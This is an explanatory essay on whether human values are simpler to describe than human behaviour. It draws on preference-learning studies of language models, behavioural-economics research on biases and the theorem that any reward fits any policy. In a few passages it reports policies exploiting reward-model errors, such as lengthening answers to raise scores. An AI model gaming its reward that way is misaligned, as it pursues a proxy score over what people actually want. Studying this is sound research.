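How much the policy reveals about Mina's preferences depends on the situations it covers. If it also specified what she would order from every possible menu of two meals, a short program could use it to rank all 100 meals. The policy would then take at least as many bits as the ranking, up to a constant. To reveal her cardinal utilities, it would have to cover menus of lotteries over meals too.

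Someone who says that a person's behaviour is simpler than her values should therefore state whether "behaviour" means what she does in her actual life or what she would do in any situation. The second meaning seems more relevant to AI safety, because a powerful AI could bring about outcomes that nobody has ever been able to choose, and a policy for ordinary life may give no guidance about them.

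### Learning a reward from data

A learner may need fewer examples to find a reward than to find a policy, even if the shortest programs for the two have similar lengths. Abbeel and Ng proved an early result of this kind. If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, the number of demonstrations sufficient to match an expert depends on k, not on the number of states. Their example grid has 64 features and 16,384 states.

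Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, where the policy is the model. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers collect pairs of responses and record which response in each pair people preferred. An offline method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to these preferences directly. An online method first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the policy on new responses that the reward model has scored.

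In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the online method usually works better. Its reward model learns from the same preferences as the offline policy, so training the policy through that model can lose information but can't add any.

They began by proving that the two methods should give the same result under ideal conditions. Any policy π also defines a reward for a response y, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

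r_π(y) = Σ log π(token | text before it).

Both methods assume that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' rewards. If the available reward models are exactly the functions r_π defined by the available policies π, both methods fit the same data with the same set of functions, so they find the same best r_π. The online method then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. For the reward r_π, that policy is π.

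The theorem assumes perfect optimisation. A second version adds the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, and also assumes that the best policies are among those available.

Swamy and colleagues found that online training outperformed offline training in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The policies and reward models started from the same model and used the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs, and both methods used DPO as the optimiser. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. When the researchers varied the amount of preference data, online training stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved policies that had already been trained offline on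 the same preferences.

The researchers tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from having more examples. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one, which is called a generation-verification gap. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, training a reward model first restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. On the 10-by-10 grid, this would be like choosing among 100 policies, one for each goal, instead of 4^99 tables of moves.

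Two results fit this explanation. Reward models that score a whole summary at once predicted unseen preferences more accurately than models that add up a score for each token. The token-by-token models have the same form as a policy, so they may have had to learn something more complicated. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

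Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap in two tests. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words of a human-written one. A model that can compute this reward must know the human summaries, so it can produce an excellent summary by copying. Online training gave no improvement, even though the scores had not reached their limit, since further offline training raised them slightly.

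Both results are what the explanation predicts, but they aren't decisive because each test also changed other things. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preferences for them.

None of this shows that the reward has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the policy. Online training is a program that takes the starting model, the prompts, the random numbers and the reward model, and outputs the final policy. If the other inputs aren't counted, the policy takes at most a constant number of bits more than the reward model, however many examples it would take to learn the policy directly. Parameter counts don't show which is more complex either, because the space a model takes to store is only an upper limit on its complexity. At 16 bits per parameter, that limit is about 22 billion bits for the smallest of the Pythia models.

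### Later evidence

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews several other studies in which repeatedly collecting new preference pairs from the updated model gave much stronger results than standard offline DPO. These results are further evidence that online training tends to do better, but they don't support any particular explanation.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that token-by-token reward models do worse because they also have to learn to generate good responses. They prove that such a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones even when training raises its probability of producing a correct one by no more than a fixed factor. If the starting model gives a correct answer one time in a billion and the factor is 150, the trained model is still right less than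 once in six million attempts.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, confirmed this. A token-by-token reward model based on Pythia-1B generated no valid routes, but it picked the valid route from a pair 99.3 percent of the time on new networks. A model that scored the whole response picked the valid route 98.0 percent of the time.

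Razin and colleagues argue that token-by-token models do worse because they rely too much on particular words. In one experiment, they trained both types of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both were perfect on the original wording, but on paraphrases the whole-response models were still perfect and the token-by-token models were right only about 2 percent of the time. The lower accuracy that Swamy and colleagues found could have the same cause, so it is weak evidence that policies are more complex than rewards. This objection doesn't explain why small reward models did so well.

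That finding may not hold in other settings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark and about 3 percent higher accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. On code, the differences were within 1 percent. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers.

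The findings may differ because the policies optimised the reward to different degrees. Picking the best of a few summaries gives a policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model than a long training run does. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the reward model fixed and varied the size of the policy. When the reward model reasoned before judging, the policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak performance but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around 320 steps, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. Larger policies may exploit the reward model's errors sooner, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause. If they do, the shortest adequate description of what people want could depend on the capability of the agent using it.

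*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the view that rewards are easier to learn than policies. Learning the reward first does at least as well as DPO when the available reward models include the true reward but the available policies don't include the best one. In the opposite case, where the policies include the best one but the reward models don't include the true reward, DPO does at least as well. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 showed both patterns.

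They also analysed a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n examples, the error in the reward can shrink roughly as k log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. They cite evidence that 4.2 to 7.5 percent of the features can be enough for an effective reward model. If 50 of 1,000 features are relevant, k log(d) is about 345, so learning the reward would need roughly a third as many examples as DPO, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves open.

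DPO does worse because the policy's choice of the first token has to account for the second. Its parameters therefore combine the reward with the value function, and most of them can be nonzero even when only a few features affect the reward. This adds little to the policy's complexity under K, because naming the 50 relevant features takes about 282 bits and, given the reference model, a short program can compute all the policy's parameters from those features and their weights.

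## What human biases and errors add to a policy

A person's mistakes can take many more bits to describe than her goals if each mistake needs its own entry. They take far fewer if a single rule produces them, or if the policy gives only the probability of each action. Studies of human choices suggest that much of the bias follows rules, but the models that predict people best are so large that their size is a poor measure of how complex the biases are.

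### What a policy contains besides values

Suppose Mina orders curry on a night when the kitchen has none left. Her order reflects her liking for curry and her false belief that the kitchen has some. A full description of her behaviour also has to cover her skills, such as reading a menu in French, and her habits, such as always asking for the same drink. She may also have systematic biases, such as a tendency to choose whatever the waiter mentions last, and she sometimes points at the wrong line of the menu by accident.

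The bound on optimal policies extends to her actual policy if we replace the environment with her beliefs about it, and the perfect planner with one that has her skills, habits and biases:

K(policy) ≤ K(reward) + K(beliefs) + K(planner) + c.

This is only an upper limit, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal which parts of a policy are biases.

A more skilled policy doesn't always take more bits to describe. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game. Reproducing the moves of a human player who makes her own particular mistakes could take a much longer program, even though she plays worse.

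### Slips, habits and error rates

Take the 10-by-10 grid again, where naming the goal takes 6.6 bits. The planner settles ties by a fixed rule, so each of the other 99 squares has one intended move and three others. Now suppose the walker makes one of the other moves on ten arbitrary squares, and repeats it whenever it returns to them. Naming the ten squares takes 43.8 bits and naming the moves takes another 15.8. The errors therefore take about 60 bits, nine times as many as the goal. (The figure is slightly lower if swapping one equally good move for another doesn't count as an error.)

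A regular habit takes far fewer bits to describe than arbitrary errors do. Suppose the walker always moves up in one particular column, wherever the goal is. With 20 rows and columns and four directions to choose from, specifying such a habit takes 6.3 bits, plus some fixed code to define how these habits work. The habit can still send the walker the wrong way on as many as ten squares. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the habit takes 13 bits, while arbitrary errors on 1,000 squares take about 13,000.

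If the walker slips at random, independently at each step, a description of its policy doesn't need to list the squares where it errs. The walker makes the intended move 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. Describing this adds some fixed code and the error rate to the error-free policy. The error rate takes 6.7 bits to specify to the nearest percentage point. The total addition is the same for a grid of any size.

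The individual slips are then part of the record of what the walker did, not part of its policy. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) describes a standard way to separate the two, called a two-part code. The first part specifies a model that gives probabilities, and the second uses the model to encode the data, using log₂(1/p) bits for an event with probability p. If the walker visits each of the 99 squares once and slips ten times, the second part takes about 63 bits. Another tour with ten slips would add about 63 bits to the second part without making the policy any longer.

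A theory of people's motives may not shorten the description of their choices unless it allows for random error. Cueva reanalysed an experiment in which 96 people each chose one of eight strategies for a game about cooperation. In the best theory, people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A version that only sorted strategies into predicted and unpredicted needed 3.2 bits to encode each person's choice, more than the 3 bits needed to name one of eight strategies with no theory. A version in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake needed 2.7 bits. Both figures include a penalty for the theory's flexibility.

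### Anchoring

Some biases depend on details that have nothing to do with the options. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that their answers might lead to a real purchase.

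The irrelevant number, or anchor, affected the stated price of every product. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, about 3.5 times the $16.09 offered by those in the lowest fifth. The ratio was between 3.0 and 3.2 for a trackball and two wines, 2.3 for a design book and 2.2 for Belgian chocolates. These ratios are rough because each fifth contained only about 11 students.

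A rule that raises the price in line with the anchor needs little more than one number per product, for the strength of the effect. The rule explains only a small part of the variation in prices, since the correlation between anchor and price ranged from 0.32 for the book to 0.52 for the keyboard. If the prices followed a normal distribution, knowing a student's anchor would save about 0.08 bits when recording her price for the book and 0.22 bits for the keyboard.

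The anchors had little effect on rankings. Over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other. An estimator who encoded only these rankings would hardly notice the bias, but one who encoded money values could count the influence of a student's social security number as part of the student's tastes. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on a point within it when they make their first decision, and keep later decisions consistent with the first. In their example, someone's range for an ordinary wine is $5 to $30, which contains 26 whole-dollar prices, so up to 4.7 bits of the price she states would come from the circumstances.

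Trying the product first doesn't remove the effect. In another of their experiments, 132 people listened to an unpleasant sound and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents wanted 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that some people who have sampled an experience still have no settled sense of whether it is good or bad. For them, the situation might determine even the sign of the utility, which is a single bit.

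### Ten thousand choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, measured how much better a model predicts human choices when it allows for several kinds of departure from expected utility. They collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. For each theory, they built its assumptions into a neural network and trained it to find the best version of the theory, instead of choosing a formula themselves.

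Their version of expected utility learns a utility for each payoff. Prospect theory also allows for people distorting probabilities, for example by giving unlikely outcomes too much weight. The most general network is context-dependent, so anything about one gamble can affect how people judge the other. The table gives the share of problems on which each model predicted the majority's choice, and the number of bits needed to correct its predictions on all 9,831 problems.

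| Model | Majority choices predicted | Bits for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% | 6,810 |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% | 6,610 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 6,200 |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% | 6,040 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats errors as equally likely on every problem and ignores the size of each majority. With no model, describing the majority choices takes up to 9,831 bits. Expected utility reduces this by about 3,000 bits, distorted probabilities by another 200, and context by about 570 more. The column doesn't include the bits needed to specify the models themselves, so by this measure the context-dependent network gives a shorter total description than expected utility only if it takes less than about 770 more bits to specify than expected utility does.

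The mixture of theories gets most of the benefit of context from a simpler structure. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities. How it blends them depends on both gambles. When one gamble is better than the other whatever happens, the model predicts a fixed chance that people choose the worse one.

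Peterson and colleagues also tested which kinds of context matter for predicting people's choices. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped much more, and letting the probabilities interact as well added little. These biases therefore look more like a consistent habit than a list of unrelated errors. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) also found context-dependence in a study of over 2,400 strategic games.

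These results describe a group's choices, and a group's policy can be simpler or more complex than any one member's. If 60 percent of people choose a gamble, each person might choose inconsistently, or people might have different but stable tastes. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, it predicted their choices somewhat better than a standard version of prospect theory, with an average squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

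### Accuracy and flexibility

A flexible model may predict well only because it could have fitted almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate a model's accuracy from its flexibility with two measures. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that the model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

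To measure a model's restrictiveness, a program generates random patterns of behaviour that meet some minimal conditions and fits the model to each one. It divides the model's error on each pattern by the naive rule's error, and restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A value near 0 means the model can fit nearly any pattern, and a value near 1 means it rules out most of them.

They applied both measures to data on 25 gambles, where people stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each gamble. The naive rule, which predicted that people would state the gamble's average payout, had an error of 98.32. A three-parameter version of prospect theory had an error of 63.75, and the lowest achievable error was about 61.87. Prospect theory therefore reduced the error by 34.57 out of a possible 36.45, which gives a completeness of 0.95. The random patterns only had to keep each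 gamble's value between its two prizes and never give a lower value to a gamble with better prizes or better odds.

| What the model can adjust | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility curve (expected utility) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Utility curve and one feature of probability weighting | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Two features of probability weighting | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
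| All three | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The model with only two parameters for probability weighting predicts nearly as well as the full version. Adding the utility curve raises completeness by 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, so the full version allows many more patterns for a small gain in accuracy.

Expected utility did badly here, but in Peterson's data it did almost as well as prospect theory. The studies used different gambles and different measures of success, and Fudenberg and colleagues also fixed the shape of the utility curve in advance. According to *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), completeness changes with the dataset and the features available to the models. Neither result is a general measure of how biased people are.

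The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its flexibility. Cueva compared two models of choice under risk, each with two parameters. In the first, both parameters affect how sharply the utility curve bends, so their effects overlap. In the second, one parameter controls the curvature of the probability weighting and the other controls its height, so together they can fit many more patterns. For the same 50 gambles, the penalty for flexibility was 2.7 bits for the first model and 7.4 bits for the second. When Cueva simulated data from the first model, standard methods that penalise the number of parameters picked that model only 48 percent of the time, while the method that penalises flexibility picked it 99 percent of the time.

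The number of parameters is an even worse guide to K, because a single parameter can hold a million arbitrary digits and a one-line program can set a billion parameters to zero. Restrictiveness doesn't measure K either, because it describes a family of policies and K describes one policy. The family "any pattern at all" has a restrictiveness of 0 and a very short description. The bits are needed to specify which pattern in the family a person follows.

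Restrictiveness is still useful for comparing models whose inner workings are hard to describe. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extended the measure to language models by giving them examples from made-up patterns and measuring how well they predicted the rest. A language model that answered directly and an agent that wrote and ran code were almost equally complete on real data about gambles, but the agent was much less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as either and substantially more restrictive.

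### Centaur

The difference between a model's size and its complexity is much larger for Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. Encoding a choice took an average of about 0.63 bits using Centaur's predictions, 0.81 using the specialised models' and 0.84 using those of Llama before fine-tuning. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in an experiment with a new cover story, one with a different number of options, and one on logical reasoning,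 a subject missing from its training data.

Centaur's improvement over the specialised models would save about 2 million bits across all 10.7 million choices. Fine-tuning added about 105 million parameters, which take 1.7 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. Counting those bits as the complexity of human biases would imply that Centaur makes the description of the data hundreds of times longer.

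The added parameters are much less complex than their stored size suggests, because the training program can compute them from Llama, the transcripts and a random seed. Llama could encode the choices in the transcripts in about 9 million bits. Given Llama and the rest of the transcripts, describing the parameters therefore takes at most slightly more than that. This limit is nearly 200 times lower than the stored size, and the true figure could be lower still.

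Binz and colleagues themselves found that a much shorter description can be equally good. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices much less well than Centaur did. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted, people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and this small model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

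Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) question whether Centaur captures human behaviour at all. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, they point out that predicting a person's next choice from her earlier ones is easier than behaving like her. People often repeat their last choice, so a model that always expects repetition can predict well, but if it made its own choices it would repeat the first one forever. In one of their tests, one option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but adapted less to the swap when it made its own choices, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

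Binz and colleagues had run simulations in which Centaur's results did resemble people's, including one on a task that Namazova and colleagues also used. Centaur's average score on that task was close to the human average, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. Anyone measuring a policy should therefore test how a model behaves on its own as well as how well it predicts people's choices.

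Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur then predicted people's choices less accurately than with the original instructions, but still more accurately than the specialised models. Even when it saw only the sequence of choices, it outperformed those models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Such a tendency is part of a person's policy but reveals little about what she wants.

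Centaur also lacks some human limits. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and react faster than any human. A memory limit may take only a few bits to state, so a model with billions of parameters can still omit a short but important part of the human policy.

Other critics object that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model thinks as they do. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe Centaur as a move towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar argument. The objection matters little for the complexity of a policy, which depends only on behaviour, but much more to anyone who hopes to find a person's values inside such a model.

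### Biases as good use of limited computation

Some cognitive scientists argue that many apparent biases aren't errors, because thinking takes time and effort and people use both sensibly. They call this view resource rationality. If it is right, a description of a person's policy may not need a separate entry for each bias.

Suppose Mina visits a restaurant with 100 unfamiliar dishes. Their utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reading about each dish takes time and effort that lower her utility by 0.02. If the best dish so far has utility t, reading about one more raises the best utility she has found by (1 − t)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when t is 0.8, so she should order the first dish that reaches 0.8, which takes her about five dishes to find on average. She seems biased towards the top of the menu to an observer, and her choice changes when the restaurant prints the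 dishes in a different sequence.

If the estimator treats Mina's stopping point as a separate bias, specifying it to the nearest hundredth takes 6.7 bits. If the cost of reading is already known, a fixed planner can calculate the stopping point, which then adds no bits. The saving is larger when the same cost explains many habits, such as how long she compares train tickets or how many flats she views. Twenty separate stopping points would take 133 bits, while a single cost of effort takes 6.7 bits plus the code for the planner. This shortens the description of her planner without changing her reward function.

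The description must still include how much effort different kinds of thinking take, and a realistic account of what is easy or hard for human brains could be long. An estimator who can choose these effort levels freely can also make any behaviour look rational, for example by saying that Mina finds it exhausting to think about anything but soup on Tuesdays. This saves no bits, because the bias is still in the description, relabelled as effort. The reply therefore reduces the bit count only if a short account of effort explains many biases at once, preferably with independent support from evidence such as response times.

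Anchoring is hard for this view to explain. Starting from a number already in mind could be a good shortcut in a shop, where the price on the label is usually informative about the product. Ariely and colleagues argue that their results can't be a rational response to information, since a social security number gives no information about a keyboard. A defender could answer that checking whether each number is relevant also takes effort, but would need to explain why people don't make that effort when the number is obviously arbitrary and could triple the price they offer.

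## Separating values from biases in a policy

Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about her biases. Choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour doesn't reliably help, because some absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest one. The missing assumptions may take few bits to state, but we can't get them from her behaviour.

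### Any reward fits any policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a planner-reward pair. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns R into a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

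Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so more data can't help. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, they let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

Mina's orders are therefore compatible with her loving soup, if her planner makes her order curry on most nights. When people act optimally, an observer can narrow down their reward functions by watching them in other environments. That doesn't work here, because the policy already covers every situation and the planner can still be anything.

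An AI that knows nothing about the reward can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose an AI must order either curry or soup for Mina, and one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Its regret could be 2 if it picks one, but flipping a coin lowers its expected regret to 1, which is the least any method can guarantee.

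### Three degenerate pairs

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring simpler pairs does not rule out degenerate ones, because three degenerate pairs are always among the simplest as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The table lists these three pairs, with Python code that builds each one from a function called `policy`. In the code, `A` is the list of actions, `s` is a state and `a` is an action.

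| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mina | Code for planner, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows a rule | `lambda R:policy` `lambda s,a:0` |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | She wants to order exactly what she orders | `lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))` `lambda s,a:policy(s)==a` |
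| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | She hates every order she makes | `lambda R:lambda s:min(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))` `lambda s,a:-(policy(s)==a)` |

The code is 27, 67 and 70 characters long. At 8 bits per character, the pairs take at most 216, 536 and 560 bits more than the policy. The proof that they are nearly as short as any compatible pair has three steps:

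1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair, and call its length m.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add the code for one of the degenerate pairs.

This gives a program for the degenerate pair that is at most m + c bits long, where c covers the added code and doesn't depend on the policy. No compatible pair has a program shorter than m, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

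The proof needs a language in which c is small. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the one-symbol description "0" and every other pair has an extremely long description. The information would then be in the language, just as it would be in a computer built to give human values a one-bit description.

In the published conference reviews, a reviewer of an earlier draft of the paper objected that c might be large, and that the number of pairs within c bits of the shortest grows exponentially with c. The table suggests that c is a few hundred bits for ordinary programming languages, which is large compared with the complexity of a simple policy but probably very small compared with that of a human policy.

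The first planner in the table also works with any other reward function. If a reward takes 100 bits to describe, some compatible pair containing it is at most about 100 bits longer than the shortest pair. So every simple reward function, however implausible, is part of a fairly short explanation of Mina's behaviour.

### Opposite values

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do. Then

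(−p)(−R) = p(R),

because the two sign changes cancel. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its length differs by at most a constant.

This applies to every pair, including the correct one. If Mina likes curry and is fairly good at getting what she likes, her orders also fit the explanation that she dislikes curry and is fairly good at getting what she dislikes. An AI that accepted the second explanation would try to keep curry away from her.

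If we give each pair a weight of 2^-K, a pair that is 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more likely. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the correct pair is far more likely than its opposite. But nothing seems to favour the correct one in general. A planner that maximises takes about as much code as one that minimises, and recording costs instead of rewards reverses every sign.

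In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong responds to an objection from a reader called Veedrac, who compares rewards to temperatures. We can use larger numbers for hotter objects or for colder ones, but this choice of scale doesn't make it subjective which object is hotter. Similarly, (p, R) and (−p, −R) might be two ways to write down the same facts about a person.

Veedrac could be right about this, but an AI that takes R out of the pair and maximises it still needs one bit of information to tell it which direction is good. Behaviour and simplicity don't provide that bit. Veedrac suggests that we know something about which mental states are good, and that knowledge might provide it.

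### The theorem is about the pair

The second step of the proof implies that, for every compatible pair,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c.

If a person's policy is complicated, every planner-reward pair that produces it is complicated too, but all the complexity could be in the planner. In the first degenerate pair, the reward is zero, so describing it takes almost no bits, however long the policy is. If Mina's policy took a million bits, her reward function might take a thousand and her planner the rest.

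The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on the complexity of anyone's values. Citing it as evidence that human values are complex confuses the complexity of the reward with that of the planner-reward pair. The theorem does show that we can learn little about a person's values from an estimate of the complexity of her behaviour until we know how many of the bits describe the planner and how many describe the reward.

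### Is the reasonable pair longer?

Mindermann and Armstrong call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the reasonable pair. They don't prove this and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

We can restate the conjecture using conditional complexity. Since a pair determines its policy,

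K(pair) = K(π) + K(pair | π),

up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths. The last term is the number of bits needed to separate values from biases once we know the whole policy. The conjecture is that this number is large for the reasonable pair.

One of their arguments concerns how much information the pair contains. From a planner and a reward, we can calculate how much reward the person loses in every situation by not acting optimally. For a reasonable pair, these losses would have to reflect details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolates or wine. The degenerate pairs have trivial losses, which are zero everywhere for the first two and one point per step for the third.

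They also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research found that the order of questions can affect how people describe their values. Choosing one reasonable pair would then mean adding information about a particular judge's culture, personality and recent experiences.

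Their last argument is that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour. Economists' theory of revealed preference infers what people want by assuming that they choose rationally, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. If so, the shortest program for Mina's policy applies her real planner to her real reward. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so its shortest program would have to do the same and include some extra code. The reasonable pair would then be slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs, and everything Mindermann and Armstrong prove would still hold.

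Kokotajlo doesn't believe this hypothesis, but he argues that their three arguments do little to refute it. The reasonable pair could be very complicated without being more complicated than the policy. It could also contain facts that aren't in the policy, because any particular way of generating a policy contains such facts. And physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe either, but few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

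He presses the comparison with physics further. Suppose laws L turn initial conditions C into the whole history of the universe, E. Then we can also build degenerate explanations:

- The universe starts empty, and the only law is that E happens.
- The initial conditions are E, and the laws do nothing.

Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, for the same reason as before. If this showed that we can't use simplicity to identify human values, it would also show that we can't use it to identify the laws of physics.

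Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy. His theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy, and the difficulty is in splitting it into values and biases. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need a split, between initial conditions and laws. They use it to work out what would have happened under other conditions, such as if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the initial conditions were empty and the only law were that E happens, the answer would always be E.

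A reader of the exchange pointed out a difference that seems more important. The same physical laws act at every moment, so physicists see them turn many inputs into outputs. We see only one output of a person's planner, her policy, and never its input, her reward function. To test a theory of Mina's planner in the same way, we would need to give her a different reward function and watch what she did. We could pay her to order soup, but we could interpret the result only by assuming she wants the money.

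### Do facts about bias take extra bits?

Armstrong's main answer to Kokotajlo was that the reasonable pair has to produce both the policy and all the facts about bias. He compared pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture (the policy) and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one (the facts about bias), the file with two pictures should be larger. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because the second picture adds nothing to the file if a short program can derive it from the first.

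Kokotajlo seems right about this. For the walker with a regular habit on the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the shortest description of the policy probably consists of the goal and the habit, which together take 33 bits, and some code. A program can use this description to calculate how many extra steps the habit causes from each of the million squares. A table of these numbers would be long, but it adds only a constant number of bits to the description.

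Even the shortest description of a policy doesn't show which of its parts are values. Suppose a short description of Mina's policy includes the rule "when tired, order the first item on the menu". The rule could be a mistake in her planner, or it could be part of her reward because she wants the first item when she is tired. She orders the same meals either way, and the rule is about the same length in both cases.

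Now suppose there are 200 rules like this. There are 2^200 ways to sort them into mistakes and preferences, so an arbitrary way takes 200 bits to specify. Treating every rule as a mistake, or every rule as a preference, takes almost no bits to specify. If the reasonable pair has an irregular mixture of the two, its description will be about 200 bits longer than that of a pair that treats every rule the same way. If each rule is partly a mistake and partly a preference, specifying the proportions to the nearest percentage point takes about 1,330 bits.

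This supports a modest version of the conjecture. The reasonable pair is probably longer than the shortest one, but perhaps by hundreds or thousands of bits rather than by an amount comparable to the length of the whole policy. With weights of 2^-K, a difference of 200 bits would still make an AI almost certain of the wrong answer.

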